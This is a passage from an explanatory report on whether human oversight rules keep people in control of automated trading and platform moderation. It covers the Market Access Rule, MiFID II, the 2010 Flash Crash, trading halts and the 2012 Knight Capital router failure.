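# Human oversight rules for algorithmic trading and platform moderation, and whether they kept people in control

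## Two sectors that automated early, and what human control can mean in them

In algorithmic trading, software sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up, takes down or shows to fewer people. In both fields, software took over most individual decisions years before lawmakers wrote general rules for artificial intelligence. Regulators in the United States and the European Union responded with duties meant to keep people in charge. Brokers must cap the orders they send to market, trading firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once, and platforms must let users contest moderation decisions.

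Whether those duties left anybody in control depends partly on what "control" means, and that depends on where along the process a person stands.

### How an order reaches the market

A private investor places an order through a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers, for itself or for both. The broker-dealer then routes the order to a place that can execute it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists three kinds of place in its *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021*: a stock exchange, an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers) and an off-exchange market maker (a firm that takes the other side of the trade itself).

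A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares can't sensibly do it all at once, because an order that large would push up the price. Instead, the fund gives its broker a "parent" order, and software splits it into many small "child" orders and sends them out over time. People still make choices at this stage. A broker may pick the venues, choose among algorithms or adjust an algorithm's settings, all of which the SEC counts as discretion in its *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*. After that the software runs. In the data of Beason and Wahal (2020), 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The orders had a face value of $2.1 trillion but led to only $388 billion of trades, so most of what the algorithms sent out never became a trade.

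Before a child order reaches the venue, it should pass a pre-trade control, an automatic check on its price, size or value. Who runs that check depends on how the customer connects. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's own systems. With sponsored access they bypass those systems, and in the "naked" version nobody filtered them, so a broker might not know what was being traded under its name. The SEC banned the naked version and explained why in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). An algorithm could already place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and repeated an order for 300 shares at $20, and the staff took two minutes to notice, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

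The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if software chose the price, quantity or timing of an order, even when a trader must authorise each order before it leaves the firm (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Trading falls outside the definition if software only points out an opportunity to a trader and the execution isn't algorithmic. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

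### How a post reaches a decision

When a user uploads a video or a comment, the platform's software can check it in two ways. It can compare the upload with files it already holds, as YouTube's Content ID does with the reference files that copyright owners supply. Or it can run a classifier, a model trained on past human decisions, to estimate whether the upload breaks a rule, even if nobody has seen the material before. Depending on the result, the platform leaves the post alone, removes it, hides it, shows it to fewer people, cuts off its advertising income or closes the account. Other users may flag posts the software missed, and human moderators review some cases.

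Software alone makes the vast majority of the moderation decisions that a user could contest, according to Griffin and Stallman in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments, or about 13 million comments a day. Facebook, for comparison, had about 15,000 moderators worldwide, who followed rigid scripts and had to meet demanding quotas.

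Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to appeal a platform's decision for free by filing an internal complaint with the platform. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that neither the law nor the platform's own policies justified it.

Human checks are useful at different times in trading and moderation. A completed trade usually binds both sides, so a control is most useful before the order leaves the firm. A platform can restore a post, which makes it easier to let software act first and have people review its decisions later, although a post about an election will have lost most of its readers if it is restored the day after the vote.

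### The rules in order of date

The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in January 2010 and adopted it that November. The Flash Crash happened between those dates, on 6 May, when US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, a year before the trading failure at the broker Knight Capital. MiFID II, the EU's securities markets directive, has applied since January 2018. Its Article 17 governs firms that trade by algorithm, and a more detailed regulation, RTS 6, specifies the controls. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024.

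Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for purposes that the Act subjects to strict duties. Trading algorithms are not currently among them, as ESMA points out, though the list is open to annual review. For now, older financial rules govern algorithmic trading, and neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI.

### Four kinds of authority

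Most people would probably picture human control as someone deciding a single case, such as a trader approving an order or a moderator deciding whether to restore a post after its author complains. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law places people inside automated systems, similarly defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. It also calls its own definition misleading, because people affect such systems at many other points.

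One of those points is setting the limits within which software decides, and the person who sets them may never see a case. In trading, the clearest example is a hard block, a ceiling on order size or value that the trader cannot override. ESMA expects a firm's trading, risk management and compliance staff to set it together, and expects it to hold even if a trader splits a blocked order into smaller ones to get around it. A soft block is only a warning that the trader can dismiss, so the trader still decides the individual case. A platform's policy team sets similar limits if it lets a classifier remove suspected spam on its own but has it send suspected terrorist propaganda to a moderator.

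To stop the system, a person needs to judge that something has gone wrong and have a working switch, but doesn't need to assess any individual order or post. Trading firms must have kill functionality, which lets them immediately cancel some or all of their unexecuted orders. Where a firm gets its algorithms from an outside supplier, ESMA wants the firm to be able to suspend them unconditionally, without the supplier's consent. On a platform, an engineer can do the equivalent by taking a malfunctioning classifier out of service and queuing its cases for moderators until someone repairs it.

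Human control can also mean that someone answers for the result afterwards. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls comply, and the SEC holds the broker legally responsible for all trading under its market identifier, no matter whose software generated the orders. In moderation, mainly the company answers for the result. Griffin and Stallman observe that the DSA already regulates the platform's liability for its moderation decisions, so there is little need to hold a moderator liable.

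Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight differently, into real-time oversight (overriding or halting outputs as they appear), systemic oversight (recalibrating or redesigning the system) and compliance oversight (enforcing legal and contractual duties). Under that scheme, rejecting one order and cancelling all of them both count as real-time oversight. For trading and moderation it seems better to separate the two, since a firm can have a working kill switch but nobody who could judge individual orders as fast as the software produces them.

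### When authority is real

A person can occupy any of these positions and still have no control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action), self-control (the ability to decide on the action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to avert the harm). Crootof and colleagues list similar conditions for legal responsibility. They say it is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision if they had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it.

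Human oversight under a trading or moderation rule is effective if the person overseeing the system has the information, the time, the power and a reason to change the outcome, and if there is a record of people in that position doing so. It is formal if the role exists in rules or records but rarely alters what the system does.

People who review automated decisions may lack the information or the time to judge them. A trader who approves one child order out of 130 may see a sensible price and size without knowing that the parent order is a hundred times too large. A person cannot check 1,000 orders a second, and a moderator with a quota is also short of time. Griffin and Stallman expect heavier workloads to produce more rubber-stamping. They point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

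On power, Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. A trading limit can also give a firm control in name only. The Market Access Rule requires a broker's controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", yet FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports on its *Market Access Rule* page that some firms let an exchange or alternative trading system set the financial thresholds for their orders without involving the firm. Those orders still pass through a limit, but the people legally responsible for it didn't choose it.

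A lack of power may also affect how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment with a simulated drone crash that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. These are self-reports, not measures of what participants knew, but they suggest that power and information are harder to separate in practice than listing them separately implies.

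It is easy to forget to ask whether the person overseeing the software has a reason to act. Disagreeing with the software usually takes more work than agreeing and may lead to an argument with a supervisor, so even someone with full formal power to overrule it may have little reason to do so. Boredom can also matter. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.

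If moderators reverse 1% of the decisions that users contest, that figure alone can't show whether the software is excellent or the moderators are approving everything without scrutiny. A high reversal rate shows that people use their power, but it might also reflect poor first decisions. Some changes also make outcomes worse, because people sometimes override outputs that were right. Gaube and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard and assess oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That is the better measure where data exist. Whether people change outcomes is an easier test, and a role that fails it is very unlikely to pass the stricter one.

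Formal oversight can harm the person who performs it. Crootof and colleagues discuss the idea of a "liability sponge", a human who takes the blame for a system they could not influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly criticises UK and EU law, arguing that many failures in these arrangements lie outside the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility without making that human a scapegoat.

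### What the person is there for

Lawmakers seldom state why they want a human in the process. Crootof and colleagues collect nine possible reasons, which can overlap:

- corrective: to fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias;
- resilience: to take over, or shut everything down, when the system fails;
- justificatory: to give reasons for a decision;
- dignitary: to show respect to the person whom the decision affects;
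- accountability: to have somebody who bears liability or blame;
- stand-in: to demonstrate that something has been done about automation;
- friction: to slow the process down;
- "warm body": to preserve a human job;
- interface: to help users deal with the system.

(The version that Griffin and Stallman quote has only six, without resilience, stand-in and friction. All three bear on trading. Requiring human approval of individual trades is in fact one of the article's own examples of friction, as a way to blunt the advantage of high-frequency traders.)

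The purposes require different powers, so one rule can serve one purpose and fail another. In Crootof and colleagues' analysis, someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to alter it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. Requiring a trader to sign off on every child order might therefore add useful friction but do little to correct errors if the trader can't see the parent order. The chief executive's annual certificate gives the SEC somebody to hold to account, but doesn't by itself stop a bad order.

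In moderation, the purposes of human oversight conflict more openly. Griffin and Stallman think the relevant ones are correcting the system, justifying its decisions and making them comprehensible to users. They give little weight to dignity, doubting that a badly paid worker on the other side of the world serves anyone's dignity by glancing at a post. They prefer a smaller, better-trained staff that reviews representative samples and feeds corrections back into the software. This could well remove more errors than a hurried look at every complaint, but no person would have read an individual user's post if it fell outside the sample. They accept this for a hidden comment, but want a user who loses a whole account to be able to reach a human being.

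## The 2010 Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

A trading halt is an automatic pause in trading, in one security or a whole market, that starts when prices move beyond a threshold. Exchanges and regulators set the threshold in advance, and nobody has to approve each pause. The United States had market-wide halts well before 2010, but they were not triggered during the crash of 6 May that year. Most of the American rules now in force were adopted in response to that crash.

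### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, the US futures regulator) wrote together. Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

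At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It could have asked an intermediary to handle the sale or had traders enter the orders by hand, but it used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier large sale, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

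Tying sales to volume made a feedback loop possible. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared. Something like this seems to have happened. High-frequency traders, whose software trades very fast and rarely holds a position for long, filled many of the early sell orders and built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

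At 2:45:28 an automatic CME safeguard, Stop Logic, paused the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after that. Trading firms had built automatic pauses into their own systems to give traders and risk managers time to assess the situation if prices moved too far. Many of these pauses started at about the same time. The traders and risk managers then had to work out whether their price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe that they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand and could cover only some securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

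With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were filled against "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers post only to satisfy a duty to keep quoting. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

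After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price. So people did intervene in individual trades, but only afterwards. A sale at 55% below the earlier price still stood. Many firms complained to the regulators' staff about the cut-off and the opaque process, and the staff concluded that firms can be less willing to trade when they don't know which trades will stand. The SEC approved more objective cancellation rules that September.

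### What the five-second pause did

Stop Logic pauses trading when a cascade of stop orders would move the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-Mini was 6 index points in either direction. A stop order is an order to sell once the price has dropped to a set level, and each one that executes can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, the market is in what Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues call a "reserve state" in *The Flash Crash*. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing executes, and an auction sets the price at which trading restarts. The pause lasts 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract.

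Just before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange. The last 6 of those points took five milliseconds and came from about 400 contracts in stop orders, according to the company's figures in a letter published by the SEC. After the pause, the price rose by more than 40 points. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting this rally by letting buyers come back.

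This is decent evidence for the pause, though it comes from one event. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold around 40,000 more by about 2:51, while the price was rising. More buyers had come in, and a plausible reason is that the pause let them place orders before any trades executed. But the price had already fallen far enough to look like a bargain, so we can't know whether buyers would have come back without the pause.

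### Disputes over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side, to test whether high-frequency traders had caused the crash or changed their behaviour during it, as many people first suspected. They compared, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price. This relationship was the same for high-frequency traders during the crash as on the three days before, but it changed for slower market makers. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. These results suggest that the high-frequency traders didn't malfunction, and that they were never going to absorb an order that size.

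Accounts of the fund's order also differ. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), who found that about half of the orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against a trader named Navinder Singh Sarao. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the orders were for thousands of E-Mini contracts and came just before the crash. Sceptics answered that he traded on a fairly small scale. If he could set off a crash of that size, the market would be alarmingly fragile.

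A trading halt can be useful before anyone knows why prices moved, because a price threshold works the same way whatever the cause. This is an advantage over controls aimed at one kind of error or misconduct, but it also means that bad news can trigger a halt just as a mistake can.

### Limit up-limit down

The SEC's first response, in June 2010, was a pilot scheme that paused trading in a security for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The pause could stop a fall from continuing, but only after a bad trade had triggered it. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, "limit up-limit down", which it described for investors in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. It prevents trades outside a moving price band, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge.

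The band extends a set percentage above and below a reference price. After the open, the reference price is the average price of trades over the preceding five minutes, according to an NYSE fact sheet. For shares above $3, Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives a band of 5% either way for the first tier, which covers the largest companies, and 10% for the second. Cheaper shares get wider bands.

For a first-tier share with a reference price of $40, the 5 per cent band runs from $38 to $42.

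1. If somebody bids $37.50, the bid may appear on screens, but with a mark showing that nobody can trade against it.
2. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $38, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue at $38 but not below it.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and trading goes on as normal.
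4. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. An auction then sets a new price.

(A rise works the same way in reverse, with the limit state starting when the highest bid reaches $42.)

The SEC wrote in the Federal Register (2014) that the bands are meant to address erroneous trades and momentary gaps in liquidity, while the pauses accommodate more fundamental price moves. The 15-second wait is used to distinguish between the two. If a stray order pushed the price to $38, buyers should step in almost at once. If nobody buys even at $38, the share may be worth less, and traders need time to work out how much less.

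Because the reference price is a moving average, the mechanism limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. If the average drifts from $40 to $39, the band moves to between $37.05 and $40.95. A share could lose a fifth of its value over a morning without triggering a pause if it fell gradually.

### Market-wide halts

Separate rules halt trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. A 7% fall between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, as the broker Pepperstone explains in its client guide. A 13% fall has the same effect, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

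In 2010 the thresholds were higher and were based on the Dow, with the lowest at 10%. The Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest point on 6 May, according to the SEC's (2010) slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC. A 10% fall would not have stopped trading either, because under the rules of the time that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. The people who set the thresholds had in mind long declines over a day, like those of 1987. When prices fell by several per cent in minutes, it was nobody's job to reconsider the thresholds.

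### How the halts have performed

Limit up-limit down had its hardest early test on Monday 24 August 2015. Before the market opened, E-Mini futures had hit the 5% floor that applies outside normal hours, SEC staff wrote in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Traders could not sell futures below that floor, so a good deal of selling was waiting when the market opened. The S&P 500 fell 5.3% within five minutes, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, then recovered most of the loss but closed 3.9% down. JPMorgan, Ford and General Electric each briefly lost more than 20%, according to Hedge Fund Alpha.

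One likely reason a large bank's shares could fall 20% with a price band in place is that the first reference price of the day is the opening price itself. If a share opens far too low, its band is centered on the wrong price.

Of the 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from trading at the open. Traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, so the funds' prices dropped and the halts followed. Each safeguard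 worked as intended, but together they deprived people of information they needed to trade sensibly.

In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, an executive named Browne called for fewer halts and complained about their five-minute length. His firm had surveyed fund providers, market makers and exchange officials, and found a consensus that the rules should change but no agreement on how.

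The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The index still ended those days down by about 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%, so on two of the four it fell a good deal further after the pause. It never fell as far as the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and that the thresholds should stay as they were. Its members were judging their own mechanism and had no comparable market without halts to compare it with, so the evidence is weaker than their confident conclusion suggests.

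Studies with a comparison group are less favorable to halts in general. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, matched halts with periods when the price had moved by a similar amount at the same time of day but trading had continued. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the matched periods and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours. Exchange officials called these halts themselves, usually because of news or an imbalance of orders, so they may have picked situations that were going to be turbulent anyway. The result doesn't apply directly to an automatic five-minute pause, but it is evidence against the idea that stopping trade reliably calms people down.

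A halt can also bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect trading to halt when the market is down 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to sell quickly once it is down 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) used a mathematical model to show that volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data were consistent with this.

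In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in the market and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market triggered both on the first day and again three days later, when the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The regulator suspended the scheme after four trading days. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong incentive to sell before the second. The six-point gap in the American rules gives shareholders much less reason to rush to sell.

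### Halts on European venues

European trading venues also have halts, usually called volatility interruptions. Each venue, rather than the EU, sets its own thresholds, under standards that ESMA is now rewriting. The latest draft is in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), which also covers halts. Venues that match orders in a central book or in regular auctions may choose between a trading halt and a price collar, which rejects trades outside a range but lets trading continue inside it. Either way, a venue should normally measure price moves against both a "dynamic" reference price, which follows recent trading, and a "static" one, which stays fixed for longer.

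Each limit can catch a fall that the other misses. Suppose a share is at €50, with a dynamic limit of 3% and a static limit of 8% (illustrative figures). A single trade at €48 would be a sudden drop of 4%, which would trigger only the dynamic limit. If the share fell in steps smaller than 3%, only the static limit would stop trading, at €46. The US band has no static limit for individual shares, so a slow fall can get past it.

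ESMA's draft would require each venue to write down how it sets its limits, base changes on statistical evidence where it has any, and review the method at least once a year. The venue would have to consider how liquid and volatile a security is, what is happening in related markets, and how often its halts have been triggered before. To use only one kind of reference price, it would have to convince its national regulator that this is enough. The revised MiFID II goes further by letting the national authority step in if a venue doesn't halt trading when a large price move has led to disorderly conditions. This keeps a human decision as a backup to the automatic one, although an official would have to act fast to make a difference in a crash that lasts five minutes.

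Outsiders will find it hard to check how well this works. ESMA first proposed that venues publish annual figures on how often they halted trading, but dropped the requirement after several respondents objected that detailed figures could mislead the public or help manipulators. Venues would instead give regulators qualitative information. ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission in April 2025 and said existing rules and guidelines would apply until the new standard takes effect.

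On 2 May 2022 Nordic shares plunged after an error at Citigroup, and Stockholm's main index fell by about 8% before recovering most of the loss. European halts mostly apply to one security at a time, and there is no equivalent of the American 7% rule. Sudden selling across hundreds of shares can therefore move an index a long way while many of those shares stay within their own limits. Faster software wouldn't close this gap, because it comes from what people decided to measure.

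### Who uses the pause

The people who set thresholds have real authority. The software halts trading at the levels they chose, and they have changed its rules after it failed, most obviously after 2010. But they make these decisions months or years before a halt. On the day, a halt only gives people time, and whether that amounts to control depends on how much time they get and who has a reason to use it well.

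Five seconds is hardly enough for a trader to notice that the market has stopped, let alone form a view. Most of the buyers who came back to the E-Mini during the pause were presumably algorithms following instructions written earlier. In five minutes, a person can check the news, call a client, cancel an order or change an algorithm's settings. That works for one share, but much less well for a trading desk when hundreds of securities halt and reopen on the same morning, as happened in August 2015.

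More time doesn't guarantee that people will use it to steady the market. On 6 May 2010, risk managers at trading firms had minutes to think, full power over their own systems and as much information as anyone. Many of them used the time to withdraw from the market. This was sensible for each firm, but together their withdrawals left a market where shares sold for a penny. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is useful here because these overseers meant to protect their firms, and nobody had given them a reason to protect the market. Their oversight was effective in the sense that they could change what the software did, but it wasn't aimed at the harm the public cared about.

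The mutual fund had a reason to intervene because its algorithm was selling into a collapsing price. Its staff had chosen the algorithm and its settings, and 13 minutes passed between the first order and the CME's pause. Yet the algorithm was still selling after the market reopened. A halt interrupts trading for everyone but leaves the order that moved the price in place. It is up to the firm that sent the order, or the broker that passed it on, to cancel or block it.

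## Knight Capital and the duty of brokers to control orders

In the United States, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that look wrong before they reach the market. The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when a faulty order router cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight had position limits, a risk monitor, compliance reviews and a certificate signed by its chief executive, but the router still sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes.

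### What the rule requires

The rule applies to any broker-dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, and covers the firm's own trading as well as its customers'. The broker has to cap the financial exposure that orders can create, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed the cap. The cap is called a credit threshold for a customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. If a customer with a threshold of $50 million already has $45 million of orders in the market, the system should reject a further order for $10 million, even if the order looks normal.

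People choose a broker's risk thresholds. SEC staff call this choice a matter of "reasonable business judgment" in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). They add that a broker should be able to show why it picked a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

A second set of checks is meant to catch mistakes. The broker's systems must reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. They must check orders both individually and over short periods, because an algorithm can do a lot of damage with orders that each look normal.

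A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand may also check it by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the check must be automatic. The rule therefore gives people authority over the limits and makes the broker responsible for them, rather than requiring a person to approve each order.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff, the broker must be able to monitor them directly, and nobody else may adjust them during the day. The broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of the customer, but it can't rely only on the supplier's word that the software works. It can't hand the controls to a sister company either. The one narrow exception is that a broker may sign over some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer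 and knows the end investor better. The financial limits always stay with the broker that provides the access.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November, eight months before Knight failed.

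### How the fault got into the router

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router named SMARS, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the order that settled the case, and it traces the fault back nine years. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

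SMARS still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different place in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop when the parent order was full, but nobody switched it on for seven years.

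In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS, its order router, for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated it. Once the old code was removed, "yes" would activate the new function. Technicians began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and one of them missed a server. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

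If a customer's order for 500 shares arrived with the flag set to "yes", the router on the seven updated servers would buy 500 shares and stop. On the eighth, it would keep buying after the first 500, because the part of Knight's system that recorded the order as filled did not pass this on to SMARS.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for the early trading session, and at about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began generating emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, when regular trading began, it had sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. The emails named both the router and the dead function, so they might have led someone to the missed server in the almost hour and a half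 before the market opened.

After the market opened, SMARS made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,480 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The SEC (2013) describes the 4 million as orders in its press release, but in its formal order it describes them as executions and puts the number of orders in the "millions". The trades were in 154 stocks and totaled more than 397 million shares, or about 100 shares per trade, so a check on the size of each order would probably have found nothing unusual.

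The SEC's 2010 example, in which staff took two minutes to notice a malfunctioning algorithm, was about right on speed. At Knight, senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but the firm still took 45 minutes to stop the orders, so detection wasn't the main problem.

During that time Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. They may well have suspected the most recent change, which is usually sensible. But removing the new code let the flag activate Power Peg, which was still on those servers, and this spread the fault from one server to eight.

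When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Some other investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one.

### The controls that were missing

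Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault arose after those checks. The SEC's findings correspond to the events as follows.

| What happened | What Knight had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A technician missed one server | One person copying the code | A second person to check the work |
| 97 emails reported an error | Messages that staff generally didn't read | A procedure that made the messages part of system monitoring |
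| SMARS kept buying and selling for orders that were already full | Checks before orders reached the router | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Prices moved sharply | A price cap that didn't cover orders received early for the opening auction, such as the 212 | A price check that covered these orders |
| Positions grew into the billions | Position limits and a monitoring screen | An automatic link from the limits to order entry |
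| The router ran for 45 minutes | Engineers looking for the cause | A procedure for halting or disconnecting the router |

Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer order went into its 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions built up evenly and all went into that account, they passed the limit within the first second. Exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders, because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent them.

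Knight relied instead on people watching a program called PMON, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. PMON raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind and became less accurate when trading volume was high, as it was that morning.

Knight had automatic controls that stopped trading for certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they breached profit-and-loss limits, but it had not built a similar control for the router.

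### Authority without a usable switch

The SEC's order doesn't identify anyone at Knight who had the authority to stop SMARS. The firm itself certainly had that authority, since it owned the router and needed nobody's permission to disconnect it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Knight had causal power because an available action would have ended the harm.

Knight's staff didn't have the information to use that power well. They could see positions growing in the 33 Account, but the account combined positions from several sources and they couldn't quickly work out where these came from. They also had no instructions on when to cut a faulty system off from the market, and the SEC concluded that Knight should have given its engineers clear ones. Without them, an engineer would have had to decide whether to cut off a router that carried at least 1% of all US share trading, including real customers'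 orders, because of a fault that nobody yet understood. The team understandably looked for the bug first.

An automatic limit would have stopped the router at a level chosen in advance, and the staff would have needed a reason to restart it. They could then have looked for the cause without losing millions of dollars a minute. This seems a better use of human judgment than asking people to diagnose a system while it makes 1,480 trades a second.

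### What the reviews and the certificate did

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect, and the staff involved concluded that the controls complied. But the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. It didn't address what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or the fact that PMON couldn't block an order. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The firm's description of its controls didn't cover one of its market-making desks until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the previous months.

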